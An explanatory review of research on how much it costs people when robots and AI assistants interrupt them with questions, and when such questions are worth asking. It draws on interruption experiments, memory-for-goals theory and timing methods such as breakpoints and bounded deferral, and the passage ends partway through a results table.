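# Interruption costs and human tolerance for questions from assistants and robots

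## What does a robot or assistant spend when it asks a person a question?

Robots and software assistants have only partial information about what the people they act for want. When one is unsure, it can guess, do nothing, or ask. Asking often settles the matter, but it takes the person's time and attention. Researchers in human-computer interaction, robotics and machine learning have been trying for decades to work out how much it takes and when the answer is worth it. A query is a question that an agent asks a person, either to decide something now or to learn something for later.

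A robot is clearing an office desk. Most of the job is easy, such as taking the mug to the kitchen and putting the pens in the drawer. Then it picks up a sheet of paper with a few figures pencilled in the margin and cannot tell whether to recycle it. The robot can recycle the sheet, put it back, or ask the owner, who is writing at the other end of the desk.

The owner needs a few seconds to hear the question, look at the sheet and reply. If the owner was in the middle of a paragraph, returning to it can take longer than answering did. The question may also irritate the owner or change their opinion of the robot, since asking about a scrap of paper can seem careful to one person and dim to another. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments and report that users gave lower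 usability ratings to robots that interrupted their human teammates. If the robot goes on to ask about the next eleven sheets, the owner may stop looking and say "yes, fine" to all of them, so asking now can make later answers less reliable. The robot also loses time, because it leaves the rest of the desk untouched while it waits for a reply that may not come.

A break in the owner's work is an interruption, meaning an event that makes a person leave a task, or split attention from it, to deal with something else. McFarlane (1997), in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, preferred a broader definition, "the process of coordinating abrupt change in people's activities", which covers everything from the first signal to the person's reaction. McFarlane also saw that the problem grows as machines improve, because software that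 can work alone frees its user to do something else, then has to interrupt whenever it needs the user. The most serious case in the report is an airliner crash at Detroit. Air traffic control interrupted the crew during the preflight checklist, the crew never finished it, and the plane took off with its flaps in the wrong position and crashed. Other distractions contributed, including a change of taxiing directions.

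People can respond to an approach in four ways, according to a scheme that McFarlane took from linguistics. The owner of the desk can turn round and answer, say "just a moment" and answer later, say "I'm too busy", or ignore the robot. Not all models of robots that ask questions include a cost for the last two. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) counts both the time to answer and the interruption as costs, but assigns no cost when the person gives no answer, on the assumption that the request did not bother anyone. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it is hard to believe in the case of the desk, because an owner who says "I'm too busy" has already heard the question and stopped writing, and even ignoring a voice takes some attention.

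The other side of the comparison is the value of the answer, which is how much better the robot can expect its decision to turn out once it has heard the answer. Leaving a useless sheet on the desk adds a bit of clutter, while recycling the only copy of somebody's figures may be impossible to undo. The answer is therefore valuable to a robot that would otherwise recycle the sheet, but much less so to one that leaves every doubtful sheet alone. An answer that could not change what the robot does next has no value for this decision, however unsure the robot is. It may still be useful later, if the owner adds "I never keep printouts" and the robot stores the rule.

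*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), a study of assistants built on large language models, gives a usable test for whether an assistant should ask a question. The answer must be missing from the conversation so far, the assistant must be unable to look it up, the task must require it, and the user must be able to supply it. A shopping assistant's question about an unstated size can meet all four conditions, but a question about the price shown on the product page fails the second. Under the same test, the desk robot should not ask about a printout if its owner said that morning that all printouts could be thrown away.

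### Four kinds of query

In a learning query, the agent asks for information it will use in later tasks. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a household robot shares its user's view through smart glasses. When the user drinks from a cup, the system may ask "What do you usually drink from this cup?" so that the robot can fetch the right cup another day. At the desk, the learning query would be "Do you generally keep printouts?"

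An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what a person meant or wants before it answers or acts. In one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated shopper opens with "Find me milks & creams." and leaves out diet, package size and price limit, so the agent has to ask about them. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) has to work out which dish its human partner has in mind. It can ask "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" to distinguish oatmeal from a parfait. The desk robot might ask whether "clear the desk" included loose paper.

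In a help request, the agent asks a person to do or supply something it cannot manage itself. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of its position in a building and asks someone in a nearby office where it is. The office worker tells the robot its location, and the robot still chooses its own route. A desk robot that cannot make out the pencilled note could ask the owner to read it aloud.

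A permission prompt, such as "May I recycle this sheet?" or "May I delete this file?", asks a person to approve or refuse one proposed action. Sometimes a company's rules require the agent to ask for confirmation. Zhang and colleagues exclude these confirmations from their main count of interruptions, which makes sense for judging the agent's decisions, but the customer still has to read them.

The desk robot could ask any of the four kinds of query about the same sheet of paper, in nearly the same words. But the situation of the person answering differs greatly from one literature to the next, so a finding about one kind of query may not hold for another. Someone who has just typed a request to a shopping assistant is probably waiting for the response and may be doing nothing else, so a clarifying question delays that person without interrupting much. An office worker stopped by a lost robot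 is busy with other work and gets nothing in return. If shoppers like clarifying questions, that is weak evidence that office workers will tolerate a robot's questions.

The harm from a careless answer depends on the question. If a person answers one of a hundred learning queries carelessly, the robot picks up a small error that a later answer can correct. But a careless "yes" to a permission prompt can let an assistant delete a file.

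Even among household tasks, the questions people ask depend on the task. In *Task Matters*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2025) paired 14 people who knew two household tasks with 14 who did not. The novices could learn how their partners wanted things done only by asking. When organising a refrigerator, they asked mostly where things should go and what their partner preferred, and in 9 of 14 sessions they began with preferences. When mixing cocktails, they asked about quantities, ingredients and the order of steps, and in 10 of 14 sessions they alternated between preferences and procedure. The study did not measure how much the questions bothered anyone. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a single estimate of the burden of a question would fit both tasks equally well, since mixing cocktails required questions throughout.

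### The person as a free oracle

Machine learning research on asking people questions began by assuming a person who answers willingly. In active learning, a program that is learning to sort examples into classes chooses which ones a person, called the "oracle", should label. The program trains on the labels it has, asks for the label of the example it expects to learn most from, and trains again, until the budget runs out or it is accurate enough. The simplest way to choose is uncertainty sampling, in which the program asks about the example whose class it is least sure of.

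Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, listed the assumptions behind the word "oracle". The oracle is never wrong, always answers, is the only one, and either charges nothing or always charges the same. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, add that the traditional oracle is always present and that the program only asks it for the class of a given example. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point to an underlying assumption that each example has one true label. That assumption can fail, since two people who share a desk could disagree about whether a draft is worth keeping without either being wrong.

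The assumption that every question costs the same matters most for interruption. If it holds, the learner that asks the fewest questions also has the lowest total cost, so counting questions is enough. The assumption makes some sense for a person hired to label examples, who has no other work to interrupt and whose wage covers the time. But even then the cost varies. Herde and colleagues cite the sorting of biomedical articles into relevant and irrelevant, where the time per article depends on its length, its complexity and the reader. In their own example, four experts judge how much solar and other local generation a stretch of the power grid can take. The experts may contradict each other, have no time, balk at a difficult case, or want different fees. For someone working at a desk, the cost of a question can change within a minute, depending on whether they have just finished a paragraph.

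Roboticists adopted the oracle along with the mathematics. In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007) modelled a robot that cannot sense where it is but can, at any point and for a fixed cost, consult an oracle that reveals its exact state. They said the oracle might be a human. Rosenthal and colleagues replaced the oracle with people who each have an availability (the chance that they answer at all), an accuracy (the chance that an answer, if it comes, is right) and a cost of asking. In one of their simulations, a person answers 70% of the time and half of those answers are right, so a question brings a correct answer in only 35% of cases. A robot can average out sensor noise by taking several readings, but asking the same person again doesn't help because the model assumes they will repeat their answer. The cost of asking each person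 was still fixed, and the robot knew it in advance.

Much of the research that stopped assuming perfect annotators still did not test its methods on real people. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) points out that a group of these methods had been tested on annotators simulated by machine-learning models, which may not capture how people behave. The simulated annotators always supplied a label, even though real people can refuse to give one.

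### How studies measure what a question costs

Each kind of measure captures some of the costs of a question and misses others. Behavioural logs record how long people take to answer, how many mistakes they make afterwards, and the resumption lag, which is the time between the end of an interruption and the first step back in the interrupted task. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, had a robot ask a human teammate about the teammate's goal. They varied the robot's distance (from 1.2 to 5 metres), the wording of the question and its timing (at the start of a trial or midway), and used the retrieval of a sequence of objects as an objective measure.

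Measuring only people's performance can miss the effect of a robot's timing. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), a mobile robot estimated how interruptible people were, meaning how little an interruption would disrupt them at that moment. Participants kept up their performance despite the interruptions, but the robot performed its own task better when it chose better moments to interrupt.

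Researchers can use rating scales to measure irritation and opinion, which logs do not record. People rate their agreement with a statement, or answer a question such as "Did you feel anxious about the robot's behavior at times?", usually on a scale of five or seven points. These ratings are easy to collect, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Terashima and colleagues tested a waiter robot with and without a button that let customers signal a mistake, and average anxiety was 2.2 out of 5 with the button and 3.1 without it. But the two experiments had different participants, and the robot completed 86% of its tasks in the experiment with the button, compared with 55% in the one without. Only 8 of the 50 tasks in the experiment with the button succeeded because of it, so the robot's success rate would still have been higher without the button's help, at 70%. Better service may therefore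 have reduced anxiety as much as the button did.

On the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), the standard workload questionnaire, people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Hu and colleagues gave it to the 18 people who tried EgoAsk. Each person tidied three boxes of household objects: once telling the robot whatever seemed useful, once answering its questions afterwards, and once answering them while tidying. Average workload barely differed (3.13, 3.01 and 3.09 on a seven-point scale), but the researchers' own additional questions showed differences. People found it a burden to work out for themselves what the robot still needed to know (4.67, against 2.72 when it asked during the task), so its questions also spared them some work. Questions during tidying scored 3.20 for interruption and questions afterwards 2.28,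 but the test across all three conditions fell short of significance (p = 0.096), so the evidence for an added burden is tentative. Eleven of the 18 still ranked questions during tidying first. The similar NASA-TLX scores don't establish that the interruptions added no burden, because the questionnaire covers a whole task and a few seconds of annoyance may not noticeably change the score.

Some experiments need a robot that asks questions more fluently than any the researchers can build. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person operates the robot or writes the assistant's messages while the participant believes the machine is acting alone. The researchers can then control when and how the robot asks, and test a question before anyone has written the software to produce it. But they can't observe how clumsily a real system asks. EgoAsk ran on working software, and one participant complained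 that it was still asking about the first object when the tidying had moved on to later ones. A hidden operator would probably have kept up, so the researchers would not have learned of this problem.

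## What does an interruption do to the person who is interrupted?

When the robot asks about the sheet of paper, its owner has to leave a half-written paragraph and later find the way back into it. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) argued that goals have no special store and that people forget them as they forget other things. Many earlier theories assumed that the mind keeps its goals in a stack, so that finishing one uncovers the one below. On that view, the owner could answer the robot and resume the paragraph exactly where they left off. Pooled experiments show that people don't remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones, though psychologists long believed they did, which would favour a special store. The experiments show only a general tendency to go back to the unfinished task.

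A goal, in this account, is an intention that a person holds in mind, such as "now give the exception to the rule". Every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. The model calculates activation, m, as

m = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since the person formed it. Concentrating on a goal raises n quickly. Once the person turns to something else, n almost stops growing while T keeps rising, so the goal fades.

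Suppose the owner spends two seconds concentrating on the next sentence. The model assumes that a person can call a goal to mind about ten times a second, so n is 20 and activation is ln(20/√2), or about 2.65. Ten seconds later, after the owner has dealt with the robot, the activation has fallen to ln(20/√12), or about 1.75. If the owner spent the last two of those seconds concentrating on whether to keep the sheet, that newer goal has an activation of 2.65 and is stronger than the older one. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the weaker goal is occasionally the one recalled.

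To recall the faded goal, the person needs a cue, meaning something in view or in mind that is linked to it. The half-typed sentence on the screen could be one. A cue works only if the person noticed it together with the goal before leaving the task and it is still there when they return. Finding the cue and recalling the goal take time, which is part of the resumption lag. If the person recalls the wrong goal, they repeat a step or skip one.

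Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players must set aside the goal of moving a large disk while they clear smaller ones off it. Later experiments tested it on real interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, interrupted people solving a similar puzzle and found that they took longer to recover their goal after longer or more complex interruptions. In another series of experiments, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that a brief chance to prepare before the interruption shortened this delay, while changing the visual cues during it made recovery harder. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, studied interruptions of up to a minute and also found that longer and more demanding ones increased the delay. Part of their explanation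 is that an easy interruption leaves people some room to rehearse their goal by reminding themselves what they were doing.

### Losing one's place in a few seconds

Even a short interruption can do harm when the steps of a task must be done in order. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave 300 students a repeating seven-step task whose order spelled UNRAVEL. At U they decided whether a character was underlined or italic, at N whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it, at R whether a character was red or yellow, and so on through L. The display did not show which step came next. About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to copy a few characters into it before continuing.

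When students were interrupted to copy four characters, which took an average of 4.4 seconds, they chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time on the first step afterwards, compared with 1.8% on later steps. Copying two letters took 2.8 seconds and still raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. The interruptions made students lose their place, but those who chose the right step were no more likely than usual to get its answer wrong. By the second step after an interruption, students chose the wrong step no more often than usual.

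Fading memory alone doesn't easily explain the two-letter result. An ordinary step of the task also took about 2.8 seconds, so the students' memory of their place had no more time to fade during the interruption than during normal work. Altmann and colleagues propose that attention to the current step helps activate the next one, and that looking away, even briefly, removes this help. Most errors were close to the right step. After the four-character interruptions, students repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one ahead, whereas skipping ahead was more common in uninterrupted work.

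Even after the longer interruptions, people's first step was correct about 94% of the time, although the task gave them almost no cues to where they had left off. A writer, by contrast, can usually reread the last line to find their place. An error rate of about 6% would matter far more on a preflight checklist.

### Speed, mistakes and stress

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a personnel manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails, one of them without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question. In one of these, the questions were about personnel, and in the other they were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

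In a study by Mark and colleagues, people spent less time on emails when a supervisor kept interrupting them with questions. They took 20.3 minutes with personnel questions, 20.6 with unrelated questions, and 22.8 with no questions. The interrupted people made no more errors and were just as polite, but they wrote slightly shorter messages, averaging about 29 words with personnel questions and 31 when undisturbed. The researchers think that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose.

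These times leave out the time spent on the supervisor's questions, so people did not necessarily finish earlier. They saved about two and a half minutes over roughly ten questions, or 15 seconds per question. If the average question took longer than that to deal with, the whole job took longer.

People worked faster when interrupted, but they also reported more stress, frustration, effort and time pressure. On 20-point scales, average stress rose from 6.9 to 9.5 with personnel questions and 9.1 with unrelated ones, and average frustration rose from 4.7 to 6.6 and 6.5, respectively. The interrupted work lasted only about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would get used to the questions or become steadily more stressed.

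Typing errors and polite phrases are crude measures of quality. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes research at George Mason University in which interruptions lowered the overall quality of people's work. But *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found no overall decline in the quality of people's choices after an interruption. Interruptions probably lower quality in some kinds of work but not others.

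Comparing interrupted with undisturbed work is difficult partly because interrupted people have more to do, and the extra work could itself be stressful. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, therefore kept the amount of work the same and changed only its timing. Fifty people each did 18 short main tasks on a computer and 12 extra ones, in which they chose a headline for a news summary or decided whether to trade imaginary shares. Half the people got each extra task about midway through a main task, where it covered the screen, and the other half got it between two main tasks.

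The table lists the main tasks from hardest to easiest, as the participants ranked them. The times come only from the group with mid-task interruptions and leave out the time spent on the extra task. The annoyance scores run from 1 to 25 and compare the two groups.

| Main task | Seconds, not interrupted | Seconds, interrupted | Slowdown | Annoyance, extra task between tasks | Annoyance, extra task mid-task |
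|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding four numbers | 31.5 | 39.1 | 24% | 10.3 | 17.2 |
| Reading a passage | 45.9 | 49.3 | 7% | 10.2 | 13.4 |
| Counting words | 15.3 | 19.3 | 27% | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Reading a tournament chart | 34.7 | 38.3 | 10% | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Ticking matching words | 16.2 | 18.9 | 16% | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Filling in a form | 31.3 | 32.4 | 3% | 4.8 | 6.8 |

The slowdown of 3% to 27% is the difference between interrupted and uninterrupted tasks done by the same people. The paper's abstract presents it as a difference between the two groups, but the groups' times did not differ significantly. The evidence on feelings is stronger. On a scale from 20 to 80, anxiety rose by 11.7 points in the group with mid-task interruptions and by 6.3 in the other.

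Bailey and Konstan concluded that interruptions tend to slow harder tasks more. The pattern is loose, since people ranked reading second hardest but it slowed by only 7%. Adding and counting lost the most time. Both require people to remember a running total that isn't on the screen, whereas a reader can reread the passage. The memory account would predict this result, which suggests that how much a person has to remember matters more than how hard the task is.

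People interrupted mid-task made about two errors in every ten tasks, while the other group made one. The mid-task group's error rate was just as high on the tasks that were not interrupted. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people were holding some attention back for the next interruption. If so, an assistant that might speak at any moment can cause errors even while it is silent. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, though, and some lingering effect of earlier interruptions could produce the same pattern.

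### Where the 23 minutes come from

In the Bailey and Konstan experiment, an interruption added between one and eight seconds to the main task. Press reports give a far larger figure. UC Irvine's notice of a *Forbes* article repeats the claim that people need "over 23 minutes to fully regain focus" after an interruption, and credits it to Gloria Mark, who also led the email experiment.

Mark's 23-minute figure measures how long office workers took to return to interrupted work. In an interview with Gallup, Mark said they resumed 81.9% of this work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008), a set of slides, gives the same figures for a study that observed 36 people, and adds that they worked on an average of 1.92 other projects before returning.

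*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) describes the method in detail and gives slightly different numbers. Researchers followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a financial services contractor for about three days each, timing every activity to the second. They grouped phone calls, documents and conversations into projects and noted when a person left a project unfinished. Workers who resumed a project the same day took an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds to return to it and worked on an average of 2.26 other projects in between.

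The researchers timed how long people stayed away from a project, and people spent much of that time working on other things. They did not measure concentration. People had started about half of the interruptions themselves, and these kept them away longer (29 minutes, against under 23 for interruptions by someone or something else). The standard deviation was nearly 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a minority of very long absences must have pulled the average up, and a typical absence was probably much shorter. Mark's email experiment rules out the popular reading, since people who faced a question every two minutes still got through 12 emails in about 20 minutes.

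Long absences still set people back, and a small alert can start one. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer activity of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. They counted any switch to an email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert as an immediate response. People responded immediately to 41% of email alerts and 71% of message alerts. After an email alert, they took an average of nine and a half minutes to reopen any of the programs they had left. When they had responded immediately, they needed another sixteen and a half minutes to get properly back to work, partly because they were moving among several suspended programs.

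While they were away, they not only read the new message but also opened emails at about seven times their usual rate and wrote more of them. In interviews, they generally felt in control of when they switched, but according to the logs, they were away for longer than they realised. People returned sooner when at least three quarters of the window they had left was still visible than when other windows covered most of it. A visible window may work as a cue, as Altmann and Trafton would expect, although people may also leave their most important work in view. We can't tell from the logs how soon these people would have switched tasks without an alert, so we shouldn't attribute the whole delay to the alert.

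### What makes an interruption worse, and when one helps

An interruption that resembles the work it interrupts can be disruptive or helpful, depending on the kind of resemblance. Mark and colleagues cite an experiment by Gillie and Broadbent in which interruptions that needed the same mental processes as the main task were disruptive. Someone adding up a column of figures would presumably be disrupted more by another sum than by a question about lunch. But the office workers in *No Task Left Behind?* said that interruptions about their current project could help them think. One manager called these "interactions" and used "disruptions" only for those that forced a change of project.

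Emotional content also seems to matter. *Affective Interruptions Impair Task Performance Less Than Neutral Ones* (2026), a study of younger and older adults, found that emotional interruptions impaired performance less than neutral ones. The emotional effect of an interruption is therefore a poor guide to how much it will disrupt someone's work.

Some interruptions improve performance. Altmann and colleagues cite studies in which interruptions reduced errors by making people more alert, changing how they approached the task, or breaking up monotonous work when their attention had begun to drift. Bailey and Konstan describe an earlier experiment in which interruptions improved people's decisions when the workload was low but worsened them when it was high.

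### From alerts to questions

The first report of the headline and share-trading experiment, by Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001), opens with software that interrupts its user as soon as it needs input. But the interrupting tasks they used were unrelated to the user's work, and so was the task of copying letters into a box. Iqbal and Horvitz studied message alerts, regardless of what the messages were about. These findings apply most directly to a machine that asks about something other than what the person is doing, as the desk robot does. They apply least to a person who is only waiting for an assistant's reply.

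A question about the current task falls somewhere between the two, and the evidence on it is mixed. Some workers said they welcomed interruptions about their current project, but Mark, Gonzalez and Harris left such interruptions out of their timings. In the email experiment, personnel questions were no less disruptive than questions about hot dogs, in either time or stress. But the personnel questions were related to the emails only by topic, and knowing how many people were in the department that day did not help anyone answer the next message. In another experiment that Mark and colleagues mention, interruptions that matched the task very closely made it easier.

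The memory account gives a reason to expect this. If an assistant asks which of two dates belongs in the sentence its user is typing, the user has to think about that sentence to answer, so the goal stays active and the question may even serve as a cue. A question about a paragraph finished ten minutes ago would instead revive an old goal that competes with the present one. One EgoAsk participant complained about late questions of this sort. On this reasoning, a question about the right task can still disrupt it by coming too late, but none of these experiments compared a question about the present step with one about an earlier step.

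## When is the best moment to ask?

The desk robot may interrupt the owner mid-sentence if it asks its question as soon as it picks up the sheet. If it waits, the owner may have moved on and have to think back to answer, and the robot cannot finish the desk in the meantime.

### Four ways to choose the moment

*Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999) distinguishes four ways to interrupt someone. With immediate interruption, the robot asks at once and expects the owner to stop and answer. With negotiated interruption, it signals that it has a question and lets the owner decide when to hear it. With mediated interruption, a go-between, such as a program on the owner's phone, decides when the robot may speak. With scheduled interruption, the robot saves its questions for fixed times, perhaps every 15 minutes.

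To compare the methods, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they steered stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. A jumper was safe after three bounces on the stretcher, and 59 jumped in each round of four and a half minutes. Each round also brought 80 small puzzles in which the player had to match shapes by colour or outline. An open puzzle hid the game, which kept running.

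In the immediate version, each puzzle opened as soon as it arrived. In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced it and the player pressed a key to open it. In the mediated version, the computer held puzzles back while many jumpers were on the screen, unless too many puzzles had piled up. In the scheduled version, the waiting puzzles opened every 25 seconds.

McFarlane (2002) analysed the results in full in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*. The table shows which methods did best and worst on each goal. Where a cell names two methods, the experiment found no reliable difference between them.

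| Goal | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving jumpers | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Switching tasks less often | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Avoiding wrong matches | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Completing all the puzzles | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Dealing with puzzles promptly | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Pleasing the players | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

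One player's scores give an idea of how large the differences could be. Over two rounds, that player saved 80 of 118 jumpers with no puzzles, 65 with negotiated puzzles, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

Players who could choose when to open a puzzle saved the most jumpers, but they put the puzzles off and left more of them undone. McFarlane therefore recommends giving people this choice (negotiation) in general, and interrupting immediately where even a small delay matters. Mediation had middling results, but it might work better than they suggest, because this mediator timed the puzzles using only the number of jumpers on the screen and puzzles waiting.

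Players tended to save the most jumpers with the method they liked best, which is a reason to let people choose. Asking people beforehand how well they cope with interruptions would be less useful, since the players' answers did not predict their scores.

Negotiation also takes effort, because the owner has to notice the signal and decide what to do about it. McFarlane cites Katz's study of telephone calls, in which people sometimes preferred a plain interruption when negotiating was not worth the effort. For example, asking "May I ask you something?" first is hardly worthwhile when the question itself takes two seconds to answer.

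### Asking between steps

The robot could spare the owner the negotiation by waiting for a breakpoint, a moment between two steps of a task when the owner has little to keep in mind. Bailey and Konstan had found that people minded extra work less when it came between short tasks than in the middle of one. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey looked for good moments to interrupt people within longer tasks.

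Researchers showed 25 people recordings of someone working at a computer and asked them to note where one step ended and the next began. Agreement ranged from 60% to 80%. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be at the breaks between steps that most viewers had noted, and the worst would be in the middle of steps on which viewers disagreed.

Sixteen students then edited a document, summarised a short news film and searched the web for a publication. The experimenter picked when to interrupt them with a full-screen window, in which they had to choose a headline for a news story. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after a correction and the worst was during one. In the film task, the predicted best moment was after writing the summary but before saving it, and the worst was during the film.

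On scales from 0 to 5, annoyance was 56% higher, frustration 49% higher and time pressure 55% higher at the predicted worst moments than at the best ones. The students also rated the program 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. The paper's introduction describes the annoyance result as a 56% reduction, but going from the worst moments to the best reduced annoyance by only 36%.

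The evidence that breakpoints are better than random moments is weaker. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but that difference was not significant, and time pressure was the only rating that differed reliably. The moment of interruption had no detectable effect on how long the main task took or on the resumption lag, though the software timed events only to the second. The film also exaggerated the effect of bad timing, because the window covered what people were supposed to be watching.

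Breakpoints range from fine to coarse. In *Oasis* (2010), Iqbal and Bailey gave examples from programming. Switching from editing code to compiling and debugging it is a fine breakpoint, moving to another file in the same project is a medium one, and leaving the project to use a media player is a coarse one. In their earlier experiments, interruptions disrupted people less at breakpoints than at other moments, and the disruption decreased further as the breakpoints became coarser. Powers's *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (2019) similarly found that people resumed work more slowly and reported more workload and frustration after interruptions at fine breakpoints than at coarse ones.

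In those earlier experiments by Iqbal and Bailey, a person worked out the breakpoints in advance and triggered each interruption by hand. Oasis finds breakpoints automatically from the stream of actions on the computer, without any information about what the user is trying to do. An application specifies what size of breakpoint its interruption should wait for. Iqbal and Bailey had already tested the statistical models behind this approach in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007). The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but did not distinguish their sizes well. People were still less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications arrived at breakpoints rather than immediately.

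Waiting for a coarse breakpoint, such as when a programmer opens the media player, works well for questions that aren't urgent, like whether the programmer wants a weekly report on old code. But if a programming assistant needs to know which of two functions to change, it has to guess or stay idle until then, and the programmer has to recall the functions to answer. A fine breakpoint, such as the pause when the code compiles, is probably a better compromise for questions about the current task.

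### Waiting, but not for ever

A breakpoint may not come in time. Bounded deferral deals with this by holding a message until the person is free. If the person is still busy after a set time, the system interrupts anyway.

The method is only attractive if busy people soon become free. In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achloptas and Horvitz examined three working days of data from 113 people at Microsoft who had set rules for when a phone system should treat them as busy. The rules depended on which program was active and whether anyone was talking in the office. The 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within a minute or two. Because a message is more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one, the average wait is longer than the average spell, at about 53 seconds given the spread in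 lengths that the paper reports.

The length of people's busiest spells can vary widely, though. In a smaller study of two office workers, these spells averaged 21 seconds for a program manager and 202 seconds for a software developer.

To find the best limit, Achloptas and Horvitz calculate the expected cost of each possible limit, t:

W(t) = (c + f(t)) g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) (−g′(s)) ds

Here c is the cost of interrupting a busy person, f(t) is the cost of a delay of length t, and g(t) is the chance that the person is still busy after time t. The first part of the formula covers the case where the person is still busy at the limit, so both the delay and the interruption count. The integral covers the cases where the person becomes free earlier, so only the delay counts.

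Suppose that interrupting the desk's owner during a busy spell carries a penalty of 10 points, and that busy spells end at random after an average of 50 seconds. A busy owner has about a 1 in 50 chance of becoming free in any given second, so waiting one more second reduces the expected penalty by 10/50, or 0.2 points. The robot should keep waiting as long as the penalty for a second's delay is less than that.

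For the first two minutes, the robot can work on the rest of the desk, and the penalty for delay is 0.02 points per second. After that it has nothing else to do, and the penalty rises to 0.5 points per second. The best limit on waiting is therefore two minutes. The owner becomes free before the limit about 91% of the time. With this limit, the expected total penalty is 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 for waiting however long it takes and 10 for asking at once.

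The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions: that a question doesn't burden someone who is free, and that the owner's chance of becoming free stays the same however long they have been busy. In the Microsoft data, the lengths of busy spells varied more than the second assumption predicts, which suggests that someone who has been busy for several minutes is likely to remain so for a while. A robot that ignored this would overestimate the chance that its owner will soon be free. Achloptas and Horvitz were working on policies that update the estimate as time passes.

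### Judging whether someone is busy

Bounded deferral also needs a way to tell a busy person from a free one, which office systems can learn from examples. The two office workers just mentioned watched five hours of video of themselves at work and labelled the cost of interrupting them at each point as low, medium or high. Researchers used the labels to train a model that predicted this cost from the software in use, the online calendar, and the sights and sounds of the office. Achloptas and Horvitz describe such models as relatively accurate. They also cite a Wizard-of-Oz study in which Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues tested whether sensors could be used to predict interruptibility.

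A robot usually can't access a person's screen or calendar, so it has to go by what it can see and hear. Banerjee, Silva and Chernova (2018), in *Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects*, trained classifiers on a person's position, the direction of their head and gaze, nearby sounds, and objects such as a laptop or a mug. Someone with a mug in a lounge is probably easier to interrupt than someone with a laptop in the same chair.

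On recorded data, the best classifiers scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The highest-scoring one classified each moment separately, but on a real robot its output often flickered between "busy" and "free" when the scene was almost motionless. The researchers therefore chose a slightly less accurate model that took the preceding moments into account and gave steadier output.

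They then tested this model in a mock workshop, as part of the same series of experiments in which participants kept up their performance despite a robot's interruptions. Forty-two people built structures from wooden blocks, with breaks in between, while a robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own structures. The robot watched from a distance before approaching. For a third of the participants it waited a random time, for another third it followed the model, and for the rest a hidden person chose the moment using the robot's camera feed.

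| | Random moment | Robot's model | Hidden person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before approaching someone who was building | 16.5 s | 49.4 s | 175 s |
| Average wait before approaching someone who was idle | 19.3 s | 10.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Interruptions that fell in the middle of a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored per participant (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay before the person began to help, for requests begun during a build (median) | 45.8 s | 43.0 s | 17.0 s |
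| Combined score on two questions about timing and consideration (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

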